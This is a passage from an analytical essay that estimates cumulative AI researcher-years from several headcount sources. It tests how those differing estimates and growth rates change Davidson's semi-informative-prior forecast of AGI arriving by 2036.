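Only niplav published a cumulative total, and it runs to 2025. All the totals for 2020 here are new calculations from the authors' inputs. Most combine a single headcount with Davidson's assumption that ten people worked on AI in 1956.

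Gagné's team found that 22,400 people published at leading conferences in 2018. Growth from 10 people to 22,400 in 62 years implies that ln(1 + g) is ln(22,400/10)/62 = 0.1244, or 13.2 percent a year. At that rate the field has 28,700 people by the end of 2020, and the steady-growth formula gives 28,700/0.1244, or about 231,000 researcher-years. Davidson dates the same headcount to 2019, which gives about 183,000 researcher-years by 2019 and 207,000 by 2020. Misdating a headcount by one year therefore changes the result by about a tenth.

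### Converting the estimates

The same steps work for any dated headcount, including several collected for other purposes. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by AI, estimated yearly spending on improving AI software. It started from about 20,000 people who had written machine-learning papers in 2019, assumed that the field now had 50,000 researchers, and multiplied by a salary of $100,000. It allowed for the resulting $5 billion to be five times too high or too low. At the same salary, that range corresponds to 10,000 to 250,000 researchers, which includes both of the headcounts Davidson used.

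The narrowest counts come from complaints about a talent shortage. Slashdot's *Tencent says there are only 300,000 AI engineers worldwide* quotes an independent AI lab's estimate that only 10,000 people had the skills to lead serious new AI projects. Chen reported from Tencent's white paper that fewer than 1,000 people could steer the direction of AI research. At the other extreme, a table from the business consultancy Dezan Shira lists 850,000 "AI professionals" in the United States and about 1.2 million across seven countries. The table uses patent data for 2016, so the conversion below dates the headcount to 2017.

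The AI Index's count of papers can be used to estimate total researcher-years without a headcount. Extended back indefinitely at 11.3 percent growth a year, and forward to 2020, the series adds up to about 1.0 million papers. That is about 1.0 million researcher-years if the field produces one paper per researcher per year, or half as many if it produces two.

niplav's code adds up yearly headcounts, so it can simply stop at 2020. At central values it gives 345,000 researcher-years, or 305,000 with the second AI winter restored to the years where the code leaves it out. A range for 2020 takes more work. Varying each of niplav's four inputs separately, and combining the effects as independent errors on a logarithmic scale, gives a 38-fold range for 2025, close to the 36-fold range that niplav published. The same method gives a 23-fold range for 2020, from about 70,000 to 1.7 million.

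| Source | People counted | Headcount | Starting count | Growth per year | Total to end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | Able to steer the field | under 1,000 (2017) | 10 | 7.8% | 16,000 |
| Slashdot | Able to lead new AI projects | 10,000 (2017) | 10 | 12.0% | 124,000 |
| *GATE* | Authors of machine-learning papers | 20,000 (2019) | 10 | 12.8% | 187,000 |
| Gagné | Authors at 21 conferences | 22,400 (2018) | 10 | 13.2% | 231,000 |
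| AI Impacts | Attendees at six conferences | 27,396 (2018) | 10 | 13.6% | 277,000 |
| niplav | "AI researchers", not defined | 56,000 (2020) | 49.5 | 2.5% to 27.5%, by period | 345,000 |
| Element AI | Self-described specialists | 36,524 (early 2019) | 10 | 14.1% | 360,000 |
| AI Index | One researcher-year per paper | 88,429 papers (2018) | none | 11.3% | 1.0 million |
| Tencent | Workers in industry | 200,000 (2017) | 10 | 17.6% | 2.0 million |
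| Tencent | Industry and universities | 300,000 (2017) | 10 | 18.4% | 2.9 million |
| Dezan Shira | AI professionals in seven countries | 1.2 million (about 2017) | 10 | 21.1% | 11 million |

The totals range from 16,000 to 11 million researcher-years, and almost all of the difference comes from the headcounts. Every total calculated from a starting field of ten people equals between 5 and 13 years of work at the field's 2020 size. The wider definitions give figures nearer 5 years, because reaching a larger headcount from the same ten people requires faster growth. This offsets only a small part of the difference in headcount, so although Tencent's industry count for 2020 is 11 times Gagné's, it still gives 8.7 times as many researcher-years.

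niplav's published mean of 1.7 million looks much further from the conference-author estimate than it really is. It is more than seven times 231,000, but the mean is 1.8 times niplav's own central value. The central total to 2025 is in turn 2.8 times the central total to 2020. Comparing central values at the same date leaves a difference of a factor of 1.5.

Some of the other series show growth but have no usable headcount, so they can't provide a total. Douglas and Verstyuk use a labour series that covers a much larger group than AI researchers. Erdil and colleagues reported the research returns implied by their author counts, but not the counts themselves.

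*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, the steady-growth formula would put the companies' total past work at only 0.9 to 1.4 years of work by their present staff.

The newest headcounts are too recent to compare with estimates for 2020, because projecting them back depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. CSET's figure of 519,000 American AI developers in March 2026 implies 333,000 at the end of 2020 if the workforce grew by 8.8 percent a year, as AI publications did, but 145,000 if it grew at niplav's rate of 27.5 percent.

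### Changing one input at a time

The conference-author estimate is a good base for testing each input. The test uses the total of 180,000 researcher-years to the end of 2018, the year of the headcount, to avoid assumptions about later growth. A backward estimate keeps the 2018 count of 22,400 authors fixed, while a forward estimate keeps the 1956 count of ten people fixed.

| Change | Total to end of 2018 | Multiple of the base |
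|---|---|---|
| **Backward, from 22,400 people in 2018** | | |
| 200,000 people instead of 22,400 | 1.6 million | 8.9 |
| Growth of 7% | 331,000 | 1.8 |
| Growth of 21% | 118,000 | 0.65 |
| 50 people in 1956, same headcount in 2018 | 227,000 | 1.3 |
| Fast growth first, slow growth later | 289,000 | 1.6 |
| Slow growth first, fast growth later | 124,000 | 0.69 |
| **Forward, from 10 people in 1956** | | |
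| 50 people instead of 10 | 900,000 | 5.0 |
| Growth of 7% | 9,700 | 0.05 |
| Growth of 11% | 62,000 | 0.34 |
| Growth of 21% | 7.1 million | 40 |

In the backward estimate, the definition of a researcher affects the total most. Replacing published authors with everyone who works in the AI industry raises the total almost ninefold. Raising the growth rate from 7 to 21 percent, a wide range, lowers the total by a factor of only 2.8.

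A still lower growth rate would raise the backward total further. At 3 percent, the rate in the OECD's publication data for the 2010s, the total is 758,000. But projecting back from 22,400 people at that rate gives about 3,600 in 1956, when the field had just been founded, while projecting back at 21 percent gives a sixth of a person. Neither rate is therefore plausible for the whole history of AI, even if it accurately describes some recent period.

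Knowing roughly how many people worked on AI in 1956 narrows the range further. If there were between 5 and 100, growth averaged between 14.5 and 9.1 percent a year, and the total to 2018 is between 165,000 and 256,000 researcher-years. The timing of growth matters more than where in that range the starting count falls. A field that grows by 20 percent a year until 1985 and by 7.6 percent afterwards accumulates 289,000 researcher-years. If it instead grows at the slower rate for the first 33 years and the faster rate for the next 29, its headcounts in 1956 and 2018 are the same but the total is only 124,000.

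In the forward estimate, the growth rate affects the total most. Raising it from 7 to 21 percent multiplies the total by about 740. Even raising it from 11 to 13 percent triples the 2018 headcount and multiplies the total by 2.6. In the backward estimate, that same increase changes the total by only 15 percent.

niplav's result shows how this works with uneven growth. Changing growth in normal periods from 8 to 15 percent raises the total to 2020 from 90,000 to 1.3 million. The range for the AI winters takes it from 166,000 to 712,000, and the range for growth since 2012 from 249,000 to 508,000. niplav's own range for the starting count changes the total by a factor of only 1.5, but a starting count of ten would cut it to 70,000, a fifth of the original.

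In a forward estimate, the definition of who counts is also implicit in the growth rate, because product engineers and sales staff joined the field only after 1956. niplav never says whether the growth rates include them. If the estimate is meant to describe authors, it is too high, since its headcount for 2018 is 50% larger than Gagné's count. If it is meant to describe industry workers, it is too low, since its headcount for 2017 is less than a seventh of Tencent's count.

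### Part-time work, countries and quality

The headcounts in the table are not full-time equivalents, cover different countries, and are not adjusted for researcher quality. Correcting for these problems could in principle change the estimates as much as the definition does, which is ninefold. That would change the conclusion about what matters most in a backward estimate.

No source in the table measures how much of the year the people it counts spend on AI research. If conference authors have always spent half their time on it, the total is half as large. If the ten people of 1956 worked on AI full-time and the average share of time then fell gradually to half by 2018, the total to 2020 falls from 231,000 researcher-years to 124,000. Part-time work could explain the whole gap between Gagné's and Tencent's headcounts only if the industry workers in Tencent's count averaged 11 percent of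 their time on research, or about six weeks a year.

Sinick and the co-author found 260,000 AI authors in an academic search engine, which allows a rough check on these figures. The conference-author estimate of 97,000 researcher-years by the end of 2013 works out to about four and a half months per listed author over a whole career. That is believable for someone who wrote one paper as a student, but low as an average that includes people who spent decades in the field. The estimate from Tencent's industry count works out to two and a half years per author, although many of the people in that count never published. Unless the search engine listed many people twice, the conference-author estimate probably leaves out a substantial amount of published research.

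Many of the 200,000 people in Tencent's worldwide figure did no research. In the white paper, 47 percent of American and Chinese start-up staff worked for companies that only apply AI. Removing the same proportion from the worldwide figure leaves about 105,000 people, still including some non-research staff, and lowers the total to 2020 from 2.0 million researcher-years to 1.1 million.

A count that leaves out most of the world can be far too low. In Dezan Shira's table, seven countries published about 110,000 AI papers from 2011 to 2015. China accounted for 37 percent of them and the United States for 23 percent. If researchers are distributed like papers, a count that omits China is too low by a factor of 1.6, and one that covers only the United States by a factor of more than four.

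Gagné's count is worldwide, so its error should be smaller. But VentureBeat notes that all the conferences the count covers are in English, which probably leaves out some Chinese researchers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2019 Report* (2019) found that China was publishing as many AI journal and conference papers a year as all of Europe.

Leaving out a country that entered the field late lowers the total researcher-years by a smaller percentage than it lowers the headcount. If AI had grown at the rates quoted in MIRI's survey for researchers of all kinds, China's cumulative researcher-years would equal about 10 times its current number of researchers, compared with 31 times for the OECD. China would have 37 percent of the researchers but 16 percent of the researcher-years. The difference in AI is probably smaller, because AI has grown faster than research in general in many countries.

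The Dezan Shira table also shows that country figures can reflect different definitions. It lists 33 AI professionals in the United States for every paper published in those five years, but only 1.2 in China. American researchers cannot plausibly have been that much less productive, so the American figure must include a far larger share of people who do not write papers. Adding the two figures therefore gives a total with no clear meaning.

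The size of a correction for quality depends on the measure used, and citations suggest a modest one. The 2019 AI Index found that papers from the United States had about 50 percent more citation impact than papers from China, after adjusting for differences between fields. Dezan Shira's table gives a larger gap, with scores of 1.79 for the United States and 0.86 for China. If each Chinese paper is discounted by the ratio between the countries' scores, their combined output falls by 21 percent on the AI Index's figure and by 32 percent on Dezan Shira's. This corrects only for differences between national averages, and citations also depend on language and on which researchers know each other's work.

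Weighting researchers by pay gives a larger correction. Slashdot quotes a report that AI engineers with a few years' experience could expect base pay of $300,000 to $500,000. That is three to five times the average salary of $100,000 in *GATE*, so each of them would count as three to five researchers. If the 10,000 people able to lead new projects were all among Gagné's 22,400 authors, and each counted as four, the headcount would rise to 52,400, or 2.3 times the original. But companies also pay more when staff are scarce, so someone paid four times as much may not do four times as much research.

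The strictest standard counts only the people able to steer the field. With fewer than 1,000 such people, the total to 2020 is at most 16,000 researcher-years, a fourteenth of the total for conference authors. This is the only quality correction that changes the total as much as the choice of definition does. Because it excludes almost everyone, it is better described as another definition of a researcher than as a correction.

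Most corrections for part-time work, quality and missing countries change a worldwide backward estimate by a factor of 1.2 to 2.3. They can also offset one another. For example, halving the time that conference authors are assumed to spend on research and doubling the number of authors to include missing countries and journals would leave the total unchanged. The choice between counting only published authors and counting everyone in the industry has by far the largest effect.

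### Disagreements about facts and about definitions

Gagné's and Tencent's headcounts do not contradict each other, and better data on either group would not make the two figures agree.

The totals are closer when the groups counted are more alike. Removing companies that only apply AI reduces the gap from 8.7-fold to 4.7-fold. If half of the staff at the remaining companies did research, the estimate from Tencent's figure would fall to 570,000, or 2.5 times the estimate from Gagné's. Part of the remaining gap comes from company researchers who did not publish, and an author has to decide whether to include them.

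The difference between 21 percent growth in conference attendance and 11 percent growth in conference authors also comes mainly from what each rate is defined to measure. The two rates conflict only if a forecaster treats both as the growth rate of researchers.

Other disagreements are about history, and evidence could settle them. For example, Davidson assumed the field had about ten researchers in 1956, while niplav assumed about 50. A historian could list the people working on AI that year and set a rule for counting those who worked on it part-time. Using one figure instead of the other would change a backward total by about a quarter and a forward total fivefold.

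Another factual question is how much the field grew during the AI winters. niplav assumes that it hardly grew, but in MIRI's data AI publications kept growing quickly from 1965 to 1995, a period that includes both winters. Douglas and Verstyuk likewise found that the winters did not stand out in their analysis. If niplav had applied the normal growth rate of 11.5 percent until 2012, the total to 2020 would be 822,000 rather than 345,000.

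Paper counts are not conclusive evidence of the number of researchers, since existing researchers may keep publishing while fewer newcomers join. How the AI winters affected the number of researchers matters much less for a backward estimate. Adding both winters to the conference-author estimate, with faster growth in other years so that it still ends at 22,400, lowers the total to 2018 from 180,000 to 150,000 researcher-years.

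*Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, an analysis of 12 long-standing AI journals and of prominent papers posted online, found that the average number of co-authors per paper rose between 1983 and 2023. The number of researchers may therefore have grown faster than the number of papers, but checking this would require counting how many papers each author signs in a year.

The OECD reports 3 percent growth in AI publications, while the AI Index reports 11 percent. The difference may come both from missing recent papers and from a definition of AI that covers a wider range of subjects. Applying the two databases' rules to the same set of papers would separate these explanations.

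Evidence can also help to choose a definition if the researcher-years have a particular use. A forecaster of AI progress could test which count of people predicts it best. Erdil and colleagues wanted to choose their measure of research effort in a more principled way, but had too little data on most kinds of software to compare the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish staff numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers listed separately. With several years of such figures, a forecaster could estimate how much each group contributes to progress instead of counting an engineer as either a full researcher or nothing.

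## What the differences do to an AGI forecast

Davidson's model converts a history of researcher-years into a probability that AGI arrives by a given year. It treats research as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of producing AGI, and every failed trial lowers the estimate of that chance. With trials measured in researcher-years, his central forecast in 2021 was a 7.9 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2036, given that nobody had built it by the end of 2020. The estimates of R run from 16,000 to 11 million researcher-years, but most of this disagreement hardly affects the model's forecast.

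### Learning from failed trials

The model starts from Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1/(n + 2) after n failures and no successes. If every calendar year since 1956 is a trial, AI had failed 64 times by the end of 2020, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20 percent. But under the same rule, the scientists at Dartmouth would have had a 50 percent chance of success in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten. Davidson thought this far too optimistic, because ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly.

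He therefore replaced the 2 with a larger number, N, so that the chance of success on the next trial is

1 / (N + n)

Before any failures this is 1/N, the first-trial probability. His central value is 1/300 for a calendar year. After 64 failures the chance for the next year is 1/364, and the chance of failing in all 16 years from 2021 to 2036 is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

because all the numbers in between cancel. That leaves a chance of success of 16/379, or 4.2 percent.

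Sixty-four years without AGI lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, because they don't surprise someone who expected AGI to be hard. Under Laplace's rule, the same years lower it from 1/2 to 1/66. A very low forecast for 2036 must therefore come mostly from a low first-trial probability rather than from the failures since 1956.

To choose 1/300, Davidson compared AGI with several groups of cases. He gave most weight to ambitious technologies that an established scientific field was openly trying to build, and listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Since a list of successes leaves out the failures, he settled on a more cautious 25 percent chance of success within a century, which corresponds to 1/300. The history of inventions that transformed work and society suggested less than 1/130 a year. Data on well-known mathematical conjectures suggested about 1/170, though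 he doubted that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI. He called all these arguments "fairly weak", and thought a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more. (Epoch AI's explanation of the report gives the first-trial probability as 4 percent, but that is the resulting chance of AGI by 2036.)

### Why a trial is a 1 percent increase

Calendar years take no account of how many people are working, so Davidson also defined a trial as a 1 percent increase in R. He derived this definition from Jones's research equation, taking A as the general level of AI technology rather than the efficiency of software. With λ, the exponent for crowding, set to 1, the equation makes A^β proportional to R, where β measures how quickly further progress becomes harder. Therefore

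**A = constant × R^m**, where m = 1/β

A 1 percent increase in R multiplies the level of technology, A, by 1.01^m, whether R is a thousand researcher-years or a million. If β is 0.5, for example, m is 2, and each 1 percent increase in R raises A by 2.01 percent. Davidson assumes that every 1 percent rise in A is equally likely to produce AGI, so every 1 percent rise in R is also equally likely to produce it.

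The derivation requires β to be above 0. The evidence is that the number of researchers grew exponentially during the twentieth century while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate. If β had been 0, progress would have sped up. The assumption about equal chances rests more on judgement. It suits a forecaster who does not know even the order of magnitude of the work AGI requires.

A simpler definition would make each researcher-year a trial. Davidson rejected it because most of the researcher-years in an exponentially growing field fall in its last decade or two. Someone using this definition in 1956 would have had to concentrate most of the probability of AGI in a period of about 20 years. They would have had to believe, for example, that AGI was much more likely to arrive after 50 years of research than after 30 or 70, and nobody knew enough about the difficulty of the problem to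 justify that. The forecast would also never become more pessimistic, even after 1,000 years of growing effort without success. The definition fits Jones's equation only if β is exactly 0, or if each successive 1 percent of progress is more likely than the last to produce AGI. Davidson found no evidence that β is exactly 0 and considered the other condition implausible.

### The growth rate and the forecast

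Davidson derived the first-trial probability for the new trials from the one for calendar years. He reasoned that if AI had grown like a typical research field, counting researcher-years should give the same forecast as counting calendar years. At his typical growth rate of 4.3 percent, R rises by 1 percent about 4.2 times a year, so a chance of 1/300 per year becomes roughly 1/1,270 per trial. At 11 percent growth, there are about 10.5 trials a year, giving about 670 failures by 2020 and 168 further trials by 2036.

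The arithmetic is easier in years of typical growth. Let k be the number of typical years that AI research gets through in one calendar year:

k = ln(1 + g) / ln(1.043)

By 2020 the field has failed for 64k typical years, and it has another 16k before the end of 2036. Putting these numbers in place of 64 and 16 in the calculation for calendar years gives

**P = 16k / (299 + 80k)**

At 11 percent growth, k is 2.48 and P is 39.7/497.3, or 7.98 percent, which the published table lists as 7.9. These are Davidson's results for the chance of AGI by 2036, given none by 2020. The fractions are first-trial probabilities per calendar year.

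| Growth in researcher-years | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 | 1/300, with typical growth of 8.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 7.3% | 1.8% |
| 7% | 2.3% | 6.0% | 11% | 3.6% |
| 11% | 3.3% | 7.9% | 13% | 5.1% |
| 16% | 4.4% | 9.7% | 15% | 6.5% |
| 21% | 5.3% | 11% | 16% | 7.6% |

Raising the growth rate from 3 to 21 percent, the full range in the sources, raises the central forecast from 3.2 to 11 percent. Over the narrower range of 7 to 16 percent, the forecast rises only from 6.0 to 9.7 percent. With growth held at 11 percent, moving from the lowest to the highest first-trial probability in the table raises the forecast from 3.3 to 13 percent. A forecaster's prior view of how hard AGI is therefore matters more than any plausible correction to the growth rate.

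Faster growth has a limited effect because it adds failures as well as opportunities. If the field grows at one constant rate from 1956 to 2036, a fifth of its trials fall after 2020, whatever the rate. As k becomes very large, P approaches 16/80, so no constant growth rate can raise the forecast above 20 percent.

The rate for a typical field matters about as much as the rate for AI. Doubling the typical field's rate to 8.6 percent lowers the central forecast from 7.9 to 5.1 percent. (The heading of the appendix table with these results mistakenly still gives 4.3 percent.) If the formula instead uses the growth rates of AI papers (11.3 percent a year) and papers in all subjects (5.4 percent), it gives about 7 percent.

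The crowding exponent makes no difference. It would reduce the number of trials in AI and in a typical field by the same proportion, so it cancels out of k.

Any error in the researcher-year figures also has less effect on Davidson's overall forecast for 2036, about 8 percent, because he initially gave researcher-years only 30 percent of the weight. He gave 30 percent to calendar years, 30 percent to computing power and 10 percent to the possibility that AGI is impossible.

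### Why the size of the total cancels

The number of trials between 1956 and 2020 depends only on the ratio of the two totals:

trials = ln(R in 2020 / R in 1956) / ln(1.01)

An error that affects every date equally, such as a tenfold undercount, therefore cancels out and leaves the forecast unchanged.

The published headcounts do not differ by a constant factor, however. Most of the totals calculated from them assume the same ten researchers in 1956, so a larger recent headcount implies faster growth, and faster growth does raise the forecast. Applying the formula to four of those estimates, with each growth rate continuing until 2036, gives these results:

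| Headcount | Total to end of 2020 | Growth per year | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, people able to steer the field | 16,000 | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Gagné, conference authors | 231,000 | 13.2% | 8.8% |
| Tencent, workers in industry | 2.0 million | 17.6% | 10.2% |
| Dezan Shira, AI professionals | 11 million | 21.1% | 11.0% |

The largest total is nearly 700 times the smallest, but the forecast based on it is only 1.7 times as high. Using Tencent's count instead of Gagné's multiplies the total by almost nine but adds less than 1.5 percentage points to the forecast. Even that increase is probably too large, because part of Tencent's growth rate comes from comparing ten scientists with a much broader group of workers.

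The size of R would matter a great deal if each researcher-year were a trial. Suppose a forecaster believes there was an even chance that AGI would take no more than a million researcher-years. If R grows by 11 percent a year after 2020, a 2020 total of 231,000 gives a 45 percent chance of AGI by 2036, and a 2020 total of 2.0 million gives 74 percent.

The size of the estimate would matter slightly if a forecaster kept the 1 percent trials but based the first-trial probability on how much work other technologies required, as Davidson suggested for future research. Suppose there is an even chance that AGI takes no more than 10 million researcher-years. With 96 researcher-years done before the Dartmouth workshop and 11 percent growth since, the forecast is 8.4 percent. Multiplying the whole history by ten brings the field closer to the 10 million and raises the forecast to 9.5 percent.

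### When the path matters

An error that affects only part of the history does not cancel out. For example, lowering the estimate of research done before the Dartmouth workshop from 96 researcher-years to 20 adds about 160 failures and reduces the central forecast from 8.0 to 7.4 percent.

A change in a field's growth rate has two opposite effects on the forecast. In Davidson's example, a field's growth speeds up from 11 to 16 percent in 2020. Compared with a field that always grew by 16 percent, it has had fewer failed trials but also has fewer trials still to come. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the effects nearly cancel, and both fields have a 9.7 percent chance of AGI by 2036. With 1/100, the difference in past failures matters more, and the field that sped up has the higher chance, 16.0 percent against 14.8 percent.

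A sharper acceleration changes the forecast more. Under niplav's central assumptions, slow growth during the AI winters and fast growth since 2012 roughly offset each other, so R rises by about the same factor between 1956 and 2020 as it would with steady growth of 11 percent a year. If the headcount then kept growing by niplav's 27.5 percent a year until 2036, the chance of AGI would be about 15 percent. If growth slowed to 11 percent in 2020, the chance would be just under 10 percent. Most of the difference between niplav's forecast and Davidson's would therefore come from growth after 2020, which can't be determined from historical counts of researchers.

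The start date also changes the number of failures. Davidson considered starting in 2000, around when a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to that of a human brain. If AGI needs that much computing power, failures before then would be weak evidence about the chance of success later. With 20 years of failures instead of 64, the central forecast rises from 8 to about 10 percent. A first-trial probability of 1/100 and 16 percent growth raise it to 25 percent.

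These forecasts are all from 2021. If 2026 ends without AGI, the central inputs give a 5.0 percent chance of AGI in the ten years to 2036. Some newer forecasts are much earlier. One of the AI Futures Project's forecasters has a median of mid-2028 for when a company building AGI would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI.

Davidson's growth rates cover only people, and research by AI agents could make effective effort grow much faster. If effective effort grew by 11 percent a year until the end of 2026 and by 40 percent a year after that, the chance of AGI by 2036 would be about 10 percent instead of 5. If it doubled every year after 2026, the chance would be about 20 percent. The forecast still responds slowly because the model includes only the increase in effort, not what the agents can do.

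### Objections to the framework

The model ignores how capable AI systems are and how fast they are improving, which Davidson listed as a weakness. In 2021 this made its near-term forecasts too high, because the systems of the time gave little reason to expect AGI within a year or two. Davidson therefore suggested manually ruling out AGI for the next few years. Assuming no AGI by 2025 reduced his overall probability of AGI by 2036 from 8.0 to 4.6 percent. By late 2026, with agents doing a substantial part of the research at the largest AI companies, the same omission may make the forecast too low.

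Epoch AI called the constant chance of success a somewhat dubious assumption. In an online discussion of its article, one critic argued that it makes no sense for a specific invention. Thousands of ancient Greeks could have worked for centuries on an electric light bulb without producing one. The chance of success was zero until inventors had the necessary materials and some understanding of electricity, and then rose steeply as those improved. Another participant replied that Edison tested thousands of plant fibres for a filament, any of which might have worked. The critic answered that this search was only the last short part of a much longer effort.

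The light bulb example is a good argument against using the model for the 1950s but a weaker one against using it for later decades, because a forecaster may not know which stage the field has reached. Davidson tested versions in which AGI requires several independent achievements, which makes success in the first years very unlikely, while keeping the chance of AGI within the first century of research the same. With calendar years as trials and a first-trial probability of 1/300 in the original model, the forecast for 2036 rose from 4.2 percent to 5.4 percent with two achievements and 6.9 percent with a hundred. It rose because the chance for the whole century was fixed, so the probability removed from the early years had to go to later ones.

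This reply works only if the forecaster has no idea how many achievements remain. If three independent achievements are still missing after 64 years of work on each, the chance of completing all three by 2036 is only 0.8 percent, even with Laplace's optimistic first-trial probability of 1/2. Evidence about what AI systems can already do could therefore change the forecast far more than a better count of researchers.

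Other objections concern the first-trial probability. Epoch AI notes that the choice of comparison cases greatly affects the result. Commenting on Davidson's (2021) forum post, *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, Nuno Sempere suspected that the model counts the same evidence twice. People call AGI "highly ambitious" partly because decades of work have not produced it, so lowering the first-trial probability because AGI is called ambitious, and then lowering the chance again for each failure, would be too pessimistic. Davidson replied that the description would have been fair in 1956, since AGI would automate nearly all labour. But he conceded that knowing about the failures might have influenced his range, in which case it was too low.

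Sempere also suggested that the extreme optimism of the field's founders might justify a higher first-trial probability. Davidson agreed that it was some reason to raise the value, but not to anywhere near 50 percent. A very high value can even lower the forecast if the model allows for the possibility that AGI is impossible. In Davidson's calculations with calendar years, suppose a forecaster starts with a 20 percent chance that AGI is impossible and a first-trial probability of 1/10 if it is possible. By 2020, the chance that AGI is impossible has risen to 67 percent. The resulting forecast for 2036 is 5.9 percent, slightly less than the 6.3 percent from a first-trial probability of 1/100.

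A further weakness of the researcher counts is that people join a field partly because it is making progress, so fast growth in the headcount is evidence that earlier research went well. Davidson acknowledged that none of his definitions of a trial takes this into account. In the model, a thousand new researchers count as a thousand more people looking for AGI, whether they came because of a breakthrough or because a government paid for more university posts.
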